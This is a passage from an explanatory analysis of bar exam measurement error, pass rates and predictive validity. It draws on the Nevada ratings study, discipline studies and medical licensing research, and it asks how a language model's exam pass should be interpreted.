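NCBE reported a reliability of 0.90 and a standard error of 11.33 points for the October 2024 trial of the NextGen exam, and a reliability of 0.87 and a standard error of 11.54 points for the January 2026 trial. For the legacy UBE, the formula gives a standard error of just under 10 points, using the July 2025 standard deviation of 34.2 and a reliability of 0.92, which is in line with Kane's "low 0.90s".

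Now take a NextGen passing score of 620 and a standard error of 11.54, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve. A candidate's chance of passing is then roughly as follows:

| True score | Chance of scoring 620 or more |
|---|---|
| 600 | 4% |
| 610 | 19% |
| 615 | 33% |
| 620 | 50% |
| 625 | 67% |
| 630 | 81% |

A candidate whose true score is five points below the passing line passes about one time in three, and a candidate five points above it fails just as often. These figures are approximate because NCBE did not calculate the standard error separately for scores near the line. Luck matters much less further from the line. Someone with a true score of 580 would pass about once in 4,000 attempts.

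States set passing scores from 610 to 620, a range narrower than one standard error. A candidate with a true score of 615 has a 67% chance of passing in a state that requires 610, and a 33% chance in one that requires 620.

Graders add to the measurement error. In the January 2026 trial, two people marked each written answer independently. Their marks for the performance tasks were close enough to count as agreement 77% of the time, down from 95% in the earlier trial. On four counselling questions, one grader misapplied the marking guide, and agreement fell to between 47% and 56% before reviewers corrected the scores. NCBE calls the overall agreement strong, which is fair for the drafting questions, at 97%, but generous for the performance tasks, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

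Testers call it a classification error when an exam result doesn't match the candidate's actual competence. A false pass lets in someone who isn't competent, and a false fail keeps out someone who is. Luck causes some of these errors, and a longer exam would reduce them. Others arise because the exam leaves out something that practice requires, such as getting the facts out of a client, and adding more questions of the same kind would not reduce those.

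Kane wants licensing exams to have high decision consistency, which means that people would get the same result, pass or fail, on another version of the exam. He considers this at least as important as reliability.

### Three meanings of "pass rate"

A pass rate usually means the share of a cohort that passes. In February 2026, 351 people took the Maryland bar exam and 39% passed, according to The Daily Record's *MD law schools see dip in bar exam pass rate* (2026). Among first-time candidates from the state's two law schools, 71% and 66% passed. Everyone took the same exam, so the difference in pass rates comes from the candidates.

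The same is true of the difference between February and July. The Bar Examiner estimates that 71% of those who took the MBE nationally in February 2026 had taken it before, compared with about 24% in July. The mean score was 131.2 in February and 140.7 in July. Harder questions don't explain the lower February mean, because NCBE adjusts scores for difficulty through a process called equating, which The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* describes.

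Joan's chance of passing in Maryland depends on her own true score, not on the state's 39% pass rate. A percentile, such as GPT-4's reported place in the top tenth, depends on which group of test-takers is used for comparison.

For a language model, "pass rate" can also mean the share of repeated runs in which the model passes. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may answer the same exam differently each time. If it passes in nine runs out of ten, a tester might report a pass rate of 90%. This is not comparable to a law school's 90% pass rate, because the ten runs are like one candidate sitting the exam ten times. If the model has learned a rule of evidence incorrectly, it may get that rule wrong in all ten runs.

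Repeated runs also don't fully measure how stable the model's score is. A textbook chapter, *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), describes reliability as consistency over "replications of a measurement procedure". For a bar exam, a full replication would include new questions. Rerunning the model on the same questions captures the variation in its wording, but not how much its score depends on which questions were asked. Testers can't simply use NCBE's standard error either, because it comes from human candidates' answers.

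### How the candidates change the meaning of a pass

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 candidates take the same exam, which passes 90% of competent candidates and 20% of the rest. In the first group 80% of the candidates are competent, and in the second only 20% are. These figures are invented, since nobody has a good independent measure of lawyers' competence from which to estimate real ones.

| | 80% competent | 20% competent |
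|---|---|---|
| Competent candidates who pass | 720 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
| Other candidates who pass | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| Total passes | 760 | 340 |
| Share of those passing who are competent | 95% | 53% |

A client who hires someone with a pass from the first group will nearly always get a competent person, but in the second group the chance is close to even. The exam is equally accurate in both, but the second group contains four times as many people who could pass by mistake. The share of competent people in a group before the exam is the base rate. Law school probably keeps it high for bar candidates by screening out many weak ones first.

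A fail, by contrast, is more reliable in the second group. In the first group, 80 of the 240 people who fail are competent, so a third of the fails are mistakes, compared with 20 of 660, or 3%, in the second.

### What second attempts do

Candidates who fail can usually try again. If everyone who fails keeps trying, up to a limit, and has the same chance of passing each time, a competent candidate fails the first two attempts only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A candidate who isn't competent fails both 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and so passes within two attempts 36% of the time.

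| Attempts allowed | Competent who pass | Others who pass | Share of passes who are competent, 80% base rate | Share of passes who are competent, 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 95% | 53% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 92% | 41% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 86% | 27% |

In the group with the high base rate, the second attempt adds 104 passes: 72 competent people whom the exam had wrongly failed and 32 people who aren't competent. Most courts would probably accept that tradeoff. In the group with the low base rate, it adds 18 competent people and 128 who aren't competent.

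The table is too pessimistic about human candidates. People study between attempts, so some who pass the second time have become competent since the first. A candidate who failed because of a large gap in their knowledge will also tend to fail again, whereas the calculation treats each attempt as independent. Margolis and colleagues treat retakes as a special problem in judging how accurately an exam classifies people.

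A language model's gaps persist from one run to the next unless somebody changes the model, which limits how much repetition alone can help it. But a developer who tries several versions of a system, or several wordings of the instructions, and announces only the best result has made several attempts at the exam.

To interpret a model's pass the way we interpret Joan's, we would need to know what share of the systems that take the exam are competent to practise, and how often those that aren't pass anyway. Nobody has estimated either rate for language models. It isn't even clear which systems to count, since developers decide which ones to test and which results to publish.

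The invented 20% rate of false passes may also be far too low for AI systems. Suppose the exam passes 95% of the systems that could practise safely and 95% of those that couldn't, because both kinds know the law it tests. The share of competent systems would then be the same among those that passed as among all that took the exam, so a client would learn nothing about a system's competence from its pass.

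## Do bar exam scores predict how well lawyers perform?

To find out how well bar exam scores predict job performance, researchers need a measure of that performance, called a criterion measure, to compare with the scores. In studies of lawyers, they have mostly used ratings by people who work with the lawyers and public records of discipline.

*Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024), the main study of ratings, concluded that exam scores in Nevada had little relationship to how effective new lawyers were at their work. The study began with a disagreement over California's passing score. In May 2017 David Faigman, dean of a law school in San Francisco, complained in the Los Angeles Times that the score kept out qualified graduates. Rick Trachok, of Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners, defended the exam. According to UC Law SF, Faigman's school, Faigman asked him whether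 California's lawyers were better than New York's just because California's passing score was higher. Neither man had data, but Trachok was in a position to get some. The Nevada Supreme Court approved a study, and AccessLex, a non-profit that supports research on legal education, gave a grant.

### How the Nevada study worked

The team began with 1,414 lawyers who had sat Nevada's bar exam between 2014 and February 2020 and been admitted there. In September 2021 it e-mailed all of them, offering a $10 gift card and three credits towards their compulsory continuing education. Of these lawyers, 524 (37%) took part.

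Nevada's exam at the time consisted of the MBE, the MPT and seven of the state's own essay questions, one of them on legal ethics. The researchers weighted the scores as the UBE does. They used each lawyer's first attempt because everyone in the study eventually passed. Of the 524 participants, 84 had failed the first time.

Each participant could rate their own work on five skills, such as legal writing and identifying the relevant facts. They also gave the names of two supervisors, two peers and one judge, whom the team asked to rate them on 26 factors. (Two short accounts by members of the team, Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) and Kwon, Trachok and Faigman, in *The Nevada Bar Exam Study*, mention only the five skills for all raters. The full article is clear that the others had the longer list.)

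The 26 factors come from two professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Shultz and Zedeck (2009) wanted to know whether law schools could select applicants for their potential to be effective lawyers, instead of relying so heavily on LSAT scores. They interviewed lawyers, judges, teachers and students, and asked clients what they looked for in a lawyer. The resulting *List of 26 Effectiveness Factors with 8 Umbrella Categories* (2015) includes reasoning, legal research and writing, but also listening, creativity and managing staff.

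To turn the list into rating scales, Shultz and Zedeck held more focus groups, which produced nearly 800 examples of poor to excellent conduct. They then asked 9,555 graduates of Berkeley's law school to judge the examples. More than 2,000 responded, according to NALP, an association for legal careers, and their judgements determined where each example went on the scale. To take an invented case, a scale for fact finding might put "accepts the client's first account" next to a low rating and "finds the document that contradicts it" next to a high one. A supervisor can then look for the description that fits instead of deciding alone what "4 out of 5" means. Shultz and Zedeck tested the finished scales on 1,148 graduates and the people who worked with them.

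### What the Nevada study found

Scott and colleagues report changes in ratings as percentages of five, the top of the rating scale, so an effect of 4% is 0.2 points. This makes the effects look rather small, because nearly all ratings fell between 3 and 5. As a share of that two-point range, 0.2 points is 10%.

The first row of the table compares lawyers who passed on their first attempt with those who failed. The other rows show how much higher the ratings were for lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher (about 34 points out of 400 on a recent UBE). All figures are adjusted for age, gender, race, time since the exam and survey wave. An asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if scores and ratings were unrelated.

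| First attempt | Own rating | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Variation explained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rather than fail | 1% | 1% | 5%* | 6% | 12% |
| Total score | 1%* | 0% | 2%* | 4%* | 12% |
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 2%* | 0% | 2%* | 3% | 10% |
| Performance tasks (MPT) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Nevada essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3%* | 2% |
| Ethics essay alone | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

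The last column shows how much of the variation in lawyers' ratings a single exam result can explain. The square root of each figure is the correlation, which here runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). The largest figure, 12%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

That is the highest figure from four groups of raters. It most likely comes from the judges, whose ratings rose most steeply with exam scores. The judges may also have provided the least data, because each participant could name only one judge and many new lawyers seldom appear in court. The 6% difference between passing and failing in the judges' ratings was not statistically significant, but the 5% difference in the supervisors' ratings was, which suggests that the judges' ratings were fewer or more varied.

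### Is a correlation of 0.35 weak?

Employers use tests with correlations of about this size. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed decades of hiring research and found an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions. The average was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability. These averages are corrected for errors in the performance ratings and the Nevada figure isn't, so if anything the comparison understates how well the bar exam predicts performance.

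If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that when two of the Nevada lawyers are picked at random, the one with the higher exam score gets the better rating about 61% of the time. Guessing would pick the better-rated lawyer 50% of the time, and a structured interview with a correlation of 0.42 would do so 64% of the time. The exam's odds are too weak for a client to rely on when choosing a lawyer, but they might be useful to a large employer.

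However, 0.35 also overstates how well the exam predicts performance, because the highest of several noisy figures is usually above the true value. Peers' ratings were almost unrelated to exam scores. The performance tasks, despite their realism, explained at most 3% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.17.

Scott and colleagues write that the exam "does not meaningfully predict" the competencies of an effective lawyer. That is a little too strong for the ratings by judges and supervisors, but seems fair for those by peers. *The Nevada Plan* (Trachok, 2024) described the same results as a "slight, yet measurable" correlation, which is more accurate.

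### Who took part, and what they rated

Nearly two-thirds of the lawyers did not take part. A lawyer who was struggling at work had good reason to ignore the e-mail. Those who did respond chose their own raters, and few people would nominate a supervisor who thinks badly of them.

The ratings are generous, as we'd expect from such a process. Participants rated themselves 4.20 out of 5 on average, and every group of outside raters gave them a higher average. No peer rated anyone below 2.5. So the study has plenty of information about the difference between good and very good lawyers, but almost none about incompetent ones, whom the exam is supposed to keep out. Susan Case of NCBE had warned in The Bar Examiner in 2009 that studies based on ratings would struggle to find raters who were unbiased and equally strict.

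The 26 factors also measure more than minimum competence. A client may value creativity and good staff management in a lawyer, but a new lawyer who lacks these qualities isn't a danger to anyone. The outside raters did not rate knowledge of the law separately, though most of the bar exam tests it. If, as Kane argues, the exam checks only for necessary knowledge, a weak correlation with overall effectiveness is not very surprising, but it still counts against treating a high score as a sign of a good lawyer.

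Scott and colleagues answer the complaint about missing incompetent lawyers by noting that about half of the 84 people who initially failed the bar exam received average or better ratings. They take this to suggest that people who fail are no less effective. UC Law SF makes a stronger claim, reporting that nearly half of this group did as well as, or better than, those who passed.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. More than half of lawyers can be above average when most ratings are near the top of the scale, so "about half" may be a slightly poor result. In the same data, supervisors rated first-time passers a quarter of a point higher. All 84 passed later, many presumably after more study, and the data don't include people who never passed. Kwon and colleagues concede that there is probably some score below which nobody should get a licence.

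The study has already led Nevada to change how it licenses lawyers. The state's supreme court approved a new system in May 2025, which *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) describes as a shift away from memorising facts. From February 2027, the system will combine a multiple-choice test that students can take during law school, a performance test written in Nevada, and a period of supervised practice. Trachok, who at first defended the old exam, told UC Law SF that he would not have given up the MBE without the study.

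The results do not obviously favour Nevada's plan to drop the MBE and keep performance tasks, because the MBE predicted ratings better than the performance tasks did. Scott and colleagues suggest that the national tasks may fit Nevada practice badly, and that local ones could do better. Another possible explanation is that a score from only two tasks is unstable, and a Nevada test of similar length would have the same problem.

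### Lower scores and more discipline in California

The other studies use public records of lawyers' misconduct instead of ratings. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California between 1975 and 2016. About 2.7% had a public record of discipline, including 1,877 who lost their licences through disbarment and 1,150 who resigned while facing charges.

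Anderson and Muller had no access to individual exam scores, so they estimated them from each lawyer's law school. They took the typical LSAT score of the school's entrants and calculated the bar exam score that usually goes with it. All graduates of a school therefore have the same estimated score, such as 1605 for Stanford on California's 2,000-point scale. The State Bar released actual averages by school for July 2016. Stanford's average was 1620, and the University of Southern California's was 1562, compared with an estimate of 1570.

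They then fitted a statistical model to 104,992 lawyers, relating the estimated score and years in practice to the chance of discipline. Over a 35-year career, it predicts the following:

| California score | Equivalent on the UBE | Predicted chance of discipline |
|---|---|---|
| 1330 | 266 (New York's passing score) | 19% |
| 1350 | 270 | 16.8% |
| 1440 (California's passing score at the time) | 288 | 8.8% |
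| 1552.5 (average for those who pass first time) | about 310 | 3.7% |

California lowered its passing score to 1390 in 2020. Anderson and Muller's formula gives a lawyer with that score about a 13% chance of being disciplined. We won't know for some time whether this is right, because California imposes almost no public discipline in a lawyer's first ten years.

The figures for low scores are especially uncertain. Every lawyer in the data had eventually reached the passing score, so nobody has observed the careers of people whom California would have licensed with a score of 1330. The model estimates that part of the scale from school-wide averages. Anderson and Muller acknowledge that the true figure could be nearer 15%, or much higher than 19%.

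A more serious problem is that a school's average score is correlated with other characteristics of the school. Graduates of low-scoring schools may come from poorer families, find worse-paid jobs, or work alone more often. If any of these leads to discipline, the model's estimate for exam scores will include its effect.

Anderson and Muller therefore ran a check that didn't depend on law schools. Most people who pass California's July exam join the bar in December, and most who pass the February exam join in June. The December group consists almost entirely of people who passed on their first attempt, whereas more than half of the June group had failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had faced discipline, compared with 9.1% of the June group. Adjusting for the mix of first-time passers and repeaters in each group, they estimate discipline rates of 3.8% for first-time passers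 and 12.6% for repeaters.

This is better evidence than the model because it uses a fact about each individual. It still can't separate the effect of the exam from the effect of the school, because some schools produce many more repeaters than others. Even on the higher estimate, about 87 in 100 repeaters had no public discipline in 35 years.

### Tennessee and Connecticut

Jeffrey Kinsler, a law professor, had data on bar exam attempts by 7,256 Tennessee lawyers. According to Scott and colleagues' summary of his results, the rate of discipline among lawyers who needed two attempts to pass was double the rate among first-time passers. Muller's *A literature review of some studies about the bar exam*, published on Excess of Democracy, adds that the risk rose with the number of attempts and that the difference was greatest early in lawyers' careers. The pattern also held for discipline over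 incompetence or lack of diligence, such as failing to keep clients informed.

Kinsler offers an explanation in a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018). He supposes that lawyers are disciplined mainly for "nondiligence and incompetence", and that people fail the exam for similar reasons, such as poor study habits. For example, someone who puts off revising may later put off returning calls as a lawyer. If he is right, the exam partly measures diligence, although none of its questions are about that.

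A 2013 study of Connecticut lawyers by Leslie Levin and two colleagues found that failing the bar exam predicted later discipline, even after they allowed for information from the character check. But once they also accounted for law school rank and grades, failing was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Anderson and Muller reply that this is because grades predict bar exam scores so well. That is plausible, and it means that Connecticut may have learned little from the exam about future discipline that it couldn't have learned from candidates' transcripts.

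### Sixteen experienced lawyers

California often makes disciplined lawyers retake the bar exam before they can return to practice. Between 2011 and 2018, only 37 of 360 such attempts (about 10%) succeeded. Anderson and Muller regard this as further evidence of a link between low scores and discipline.

A small experiment gives a reason to doubt that. According to Scott and colleagues, Foster (2021) gave a simulated MBE to 16 practising lawyers who had all been named "super lawyers", a mark of professional standing. None of them would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right. If leading lawyers in good standing fail too, the low pass rate of disciplined lawyers may show only that people forget what they once memorised.

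Foster's result suggests that experienced lawyers can work well without keeping the whole syllabus in their heads, which supports the complaint about memorisation. It doesn't prove that the exam has nothing to do with legal work. The experiment tested only sixteen people, and they had nothing to gain from a good score, while ordinary candidates have a career at stake and usually spend weeks preparing. It also doesn't show whether these lawyers would have been as good if they had never learned the material.

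### When states stopped waiving the exam

All of these studies compare people who did better on the exam with people who did worse, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) instead studied lawyers who never had to take the exam.

Markovic (2022) writes in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* that many states once shared Wisconsin's practice of admitting law graduates without a bar exam, known as the diploma privilege. Four states abolished it in the 1980s, each for the graduates of a single law school. Rozema compared how often graduates licensed before and after the change were publicly disciplined. Discipline rates might have changed in those years anyway, so Rozema also measured the change among lawyers in nearby states whose rules stayed the same. The difference between the two changes is an estimate of how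 much requiring the bar exam affected public discipline.

Requiring lawyers to pass the bar exam had very little effect on public sanctions in the first ten years after admission. According to the article's conclusion, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), 1.7% of lawyers admitted without the exam received a public sanction in that period, compared with between 0.8% and 2.0% of those who had passed it. Within 25 years of admission, the requirement had cut the share of lawyers with a sanction from 5.1% to 3.9%, or 12 fewer in every 1,000 lawyers.

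This is probably the best evidence that the exam itself makes a difference, but Rozema lists several weaknesses. The number of lawyers without sanctions is partly an estimate. The comparison lawyers often worked in large cities, where the market for legal services may be different. The four states were small, and they changed other rules at about the same time, including adding an ethics exam and barring some people with serious criminal convictions. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop.

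Rozema's result also doesn't show how the exam protects clients. The exam might keep out people who would have got into trouble, or it might make everyone study harder. If it makes everyone study harder, it would do some good even if scores didn't predict how well lawyers perform.

### What a disciplinary record measures

Disciplinary records are useful for measuring lawyers' performance because they show harm or wrongdoing that an official body took seriously. Unlike in Nevada, lawyers can't choose who judges them. But discipline is a crude measure of competence. Scott and colleagues note that only about a quarter of 1% of American lawyers faced discipline in 2019, so nearly all good and mediocre lawyers get the same result.

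Disciplinary records also mix dishonesty with ignorance of the law, and only ignorance has much to do with the exam. Karp (2020) examined the annual reports of the Illinois disciplinary commission and found that incompetent representation was not a major source of complaints or discipline. This seems to contradict Kinsler, though perhaps not entirely, because Kinsler counts lack of diligence along with incompetence.

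A lawyer's chance of being disciplined depends on the kind of work they do as well as its quality. Most cases begin with a complaint, and individuals complain more than companies. A 2001 State Bar report cited by Anderson and Muller found that lawyers working alone accounted for 78% of the disciplinary cases that California prosecuted to completion. Prosecutors who break the rules, by contrast, rarely face sanctions. Race may also matter. After researchers adjusted for the number of complaints, Black male lawyers in California had a 1.6% chance of losing their licences, compared with 1.0% for white male lawyers.

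States also differ widely in how often they punish lawyers. In 2019, about one lawyer in 100 received public discipline in Alabama and Iowa, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island. Karp reports no correlation between how strict a state's exam is and how often its lawyers break the rules, and a chart published by California's State Bar suggests the same. Anderson and Muller reject such comparisons because state procedures vary so much, and a low rate may indeed reflect a lax regulator. For the same reason, the chart can't show that strict exams work.

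Their general reply to the critics is that the cause doesn't matter when a court sets a passing score. A court that admits more lawyers with low scores should expect more discipline, whatever makes those lawyers more likely to face it. They say they don't infer that low scores cause the discipline.

This is a sound forecast for regulators as long as the pattern holds for the new entrants, but it doesn't show that the exam measures competence. Anderson and Muller themselves note that men face discipline more often than women, yet nobody would keep men out of the profession for that reason. If low scorers get into trouble because they can only find work on their own, with anxious clients and little money, the remedy may be better supervision rather than a higher passing score. Anderson and Muller mention this possibility and ask state bars to measure the size of the effect by matching their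 confidential scores to their disciplinary files.

### What the legal evidence supports

In most of the findings, lawyers who did better on the exam, or passed it sooner, tend to receive slightly better ratings from supervisors and judges and to face less discipline. The ratings and the disciplinary records have different flaws, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident. Muller's review is right to reject the claim that the exam does "nothing".

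But the relationship is much too weak to judge one person confidently. Bar exam scores correlate far more strongly with other academic results than with any measure of legal work. In a New York study cited in Muller's review, candidates' law school grades had a correlation of 0.63 with their bar exam scores and accounted for almost 40% of the variation, more than three times the best figure in Nevada. Errors in the ratings and the absence of people who never passed may explain some of that gap, since both would make the Nevada correlation look weaker than it is.

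None of these studies supports treating a very high score as a sign of an excellent lawyer. The discipline studies deal mainly with failing the exam, needing several attempts, or not having to take it. The Nevada researchers looked at the whole range of scores and found that the benefit of an extra standard deviation was at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

Even this modest relationship may come partly from how people prepare. If Kinsler is right, a first-time pass is a good sign partly because it takes months of steady work, and a person who can do that will probably also answer clients' letters. A language model's score provides no such evidence about its working habits.

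## Why a weak correlation between exam and job is hard to interpret

The highest correlation in the Nevada study was about 0.35, and several were close to zero. Low correlations could mean that the bar exam has little to do with a lawyer's work. They can also occur when an exam is closely related to the work, because researchers can study only licensed lawyers and often have to rely on someone's opinion of how well those lawyers do.

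### How a correlation can come out too low

People who never pass the exam never practise, so researchers cannot collect what Margolis and colleagues consider the best evidence for an exam, which is that people who pass perform competently and people who fail do not.

This gap matters most if Kane is right about what the exam is for. Suppose everyone who passes knows enough law, and knowing more makes no difference to clients. Researchers would then find no correlation between scores and job performance among practising lawyers, just as they would if the exam were worthless, even though it was keeping out people who would have harmed their clients.

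People who pass also differ less in their scores than the whole group of candidates, which lowers the correlation between scores and job ratings. This effect is called range restriction. A lawyer's ratings depend partly on legal knowledge and partly on other things, such as temperament and workload, which may vary as much among people who passed as among everyone who sat the exam. The narrower range of scores therefore accounts for less of the variation in ratings. If scores follow a bell curve and the top 70% pass, the standard deviation of scores among those who pass is about 70% of the figure for all candidates.

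Finally, supervisors' ratings of job performance are noisy. A strict supervisor may give a 3 to work that a generous one would give a 4, and either may be thinking mainly of a deadline missed last week. Even a perfect exam couldn't predict these errors, so they lower the correlation between exam scores and ratings, an effect testers call attenuation.

### Two corrections

Testers estimate what the correlation would have been with error-free ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability here means how closely two raters agree about the same people.

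corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the ratings)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.20 and the job ratings have a reliability of 0.52, which hiring researchers often use for ratings by a single supervisor. Dividing 0.20 by the square root of 0.52 (about 0.72) gives a corrected correlation of about 0.28.

A fuller version of the formula corrects for errors in both measures. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) applied it to two Canadian medical licensing exams in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*. Doctors' scores for communicating with patients correlated at 0.14 with their scores on the written exam. The two scores had reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.92, so the corrected correlation was 0.14 ÷ √(0.41 × 0.92), or 0.23. This is a sensible way to estimate how closely two abilities are related. But it would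 make a bar exam look more predictive than it is, because a court has to act on candidates' actual scores, which are partly luck.

The correction for range restriction needs one more number, *u*. This is the standard deviation of scores among the people studied, divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. With *r* as the correlation before this step, the formula is:

corrected correlation = (r ÷ u) ÷ √(1 − r² + r² ÷ u²)

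If *r* is 0.28 and *u* is 0.7, *r*/*u* is 0.40 and the square root is 1.04. Dividing the first by the second gives a corrected correlation of about 0.38. The exam would then account for almost 15% of the variation in performance, compared with 4% for the original correlation of 0.20.

The result depends heavily on its two inputs. The table shows what an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes under different assumptions.

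| Spread of scores (u) | Ratings with reliability 0.52 | Ratings with reliability 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no restriction) | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

### Why the corrections are open to dispute

The correction for unreliability treats every disagreement between raters as a mistake. But a lawyer may draft well and argue badly, so a supervisor who sees the drafting and another who sees the lawyer in court can give different ratings and both be right. The reliability figure of 0.52 also applies to a single rater. If two equally reliable supervisors rate each lawyer and researchers average their ratings, the reliability rises to about 0.68, and the observed correlation of 0.20 is corrected to 0.24 instead of 0.28.

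The correction for range restriction assumes that the relationship between scores and performance continues in a straight line below the passing score, where nobody has any data. Kane's view of the exam gives a reason to doubt this assumption. If knowledge matters only up to the passing score, the correlation among practising lawyers is zero. The corrected correlation would then also be zero, even though the exam would be useful for screening out people who know too little.

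Among Canadian doctors, complaints had a linear relationship with one exam score but not with another. Tamblyn and colleagues found that complaints rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no sign of a threshold. For clinical decision-making, complaints rose as scores fell from 600 to 450, but followed no consistent pattern outside that range.

Researchers also need to know the spread of scores in the right group, and a figure for law graduates may be wrong for another group, such as AI models. Hiring researchers have had trouble with this even with people. Sackett and colleagues concluded in their review that earlier researchers had often corrected for more range restriction than their studies could justify. This is a large part of why the review's average correlation for tests of general mental ability was 0.31, rather than the 0.51 that people had quoted for years.

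The corrections raise the estimated correlation but add no data, so we know no more than before about whether there is a link at all. In a study of 100 lawyers, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.38, by the usual 95% standard. After both corrections, the range widens to about 0 to 0.66.

Range restriction is probably a smaller problem in Nevada than in most such studies, because the researchers used each lawyer's first attempt at the exam. The data include failing scores from 84 lawyers (16% of participants), which would be missing if the researchers had used each lawyer's passing attempt. Correcting the Nevada results with a *u* of 0.7 would therefore probably overstate the link. But the data still exclude people who never passed, and the 84 may have known more law when they were rated than their first scores suggest.

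### When the correlation comes from something else

A correlation can also make the exam look more relevant than it is. Suppose that growing up in a wealthy family has a correlation of 0.4 with bar exam scores, because wealthy parents can pay for good schools and time to study. Suppose it also has a correlation of 0.5 with ratings at work, because it helps people get jobs at firms that train them well. Even if legal knowledge had no effect on the ratings, scores and ratings would then have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. The two corrections would raise this figure to 0.38, just as they would if legal knowledge had produced it.

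General exam skill can lower or raise the correlation between exam scores and job performance. A trick that helps only in exams, such as knowing when to guess, adds noise to the scores and so lowers the correlation. Reading fast and writing clearly under pressure also help at work, so they raise it. A bar exam that mainly measured those skills might predict performance fairly well, but courts would learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the law school admission test.

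Researchers can adjust for background if they have measured it, as the Connecticut study did with grades and law school rank. But grades partly measure legal knowledge, so adjusting for them may also remove some of the effect that the exam is supposed to detect.

### What medicine can count

Medical researchers have an easier task because insurers and hospitals record what happens to patients. In *Association between licensing examination scores and resource use and quality of care*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (1998) followed 614 newly licensed family doctors in Quebec for 18 months. The province insures everyone, so they could trace the care of all 1.1 million patients these doctors saw. They also used records from before the doctors started work to adjust for differences between the patients.

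Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher sent 6.6 more in every 1,000 women aged 50 to 69 for breast screening, and prescribed inappropriate drugs to 2.7 fewer in every 1,000 elderly patients. These differences are small. If the lowest-scoring doctors had matched the highest-scoring ones, 189 fewer of the more than 113,000 elderly patients in the study would have received an inappropriate drug.

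The follow-up study, *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2002), covered 912 doctors and 3.4 million patients. The relationships between scores and practice lasted for the four to seven years of the study. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about 17 more screenings per 1,000 women a year. Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge of drugs also had a 12% lower rate of prescribing drugs that a patient should not take, although this result was borderline statistically significant.

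The 2007 study of complaints covered 3,424 doctors in Quebec and Ontario, against whom regulators upheld 696 complaints after investigation. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. On the written exam, scoring two standard deviations lower on ordinary multiple-choice questions was associated with 25% more complaints. The same difference on questions about decisions where a mistake could harm the patient was associated with 51% more. Doctors had also examined actors playing patients, but as with Nevada's performance tasks, a realistic exercise did not necessarily predict performance at work. Their scores for gathering information had no relationship to complaints.

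These researchers also looked at many other outcomes, with mixed results. In Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2009), *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study of the Association between Scores Achieved*, exam scores did not predict whether doctors chose cost-effective drugs for high blood pressure. Among male doctors, those with higher scores were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics don't cure. In the most striking result, doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on the written exam were more than six times as likely to get an unsatisfactory peer review, but only 15 doctors had such a review.

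Wenghofer and Boulet (2022), in *Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examinations and performance in future practice*, review the Canadian research and write that no study found a negative relationship. That is hard to reconcile with the result for male doctors and antibiotics. They also acknowledge that the research can't show whether people who pass are safe to practise, because people who fail never get a licence and none of the outcomes separates safe doctors from unsafe ones.

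### Certified doctors and patients' deaths

Specialist certification partly avoids the problem of missing data, because doctors may practise without it. Margolis and colleagues cite a 2002 study by John Norcini and others, in which heart attack patients treated by certified internists or cardiologists were 19% less likely to die than those treated by uncertified ones. In another analysis of heart attacks, Norcini found a difference of 15%.

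However, that analysis also found that cardiologists' patients were less severely ill than those of general doctors. Doctors who tend to see healthier patients will have fewer patient deaths, whatever they know. The researchers adjusted for specialty, experience and the number of patients treated, but hospital records may not fully capture how ill a patient is. Certified doctors have also completed extra training and chosen to take another exam, so knowing the answers doesn't explain the whole difference.

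Eric Holmboe and colleagues compared doctors by exam score instead of by certificate. According to Margolis and colleagues, patients whose internists scored in the top quarter had 17% higher odds of receiving diabetes care that followed the guidelines than patients whose internists scored in the bottom quarter. If 50% of the low scorers' patients received such care, about 54% of the high scorers' patients would. NBPAS, a rival certifying board, objects in *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care* that the study never compares doctors who passed with doctors who failed. It also quotes the study's finding that doctors who hadn't taken the exam gave equally good care. Holmboe's team thought this was probably because those doctors had done about as well on their original certification exam.

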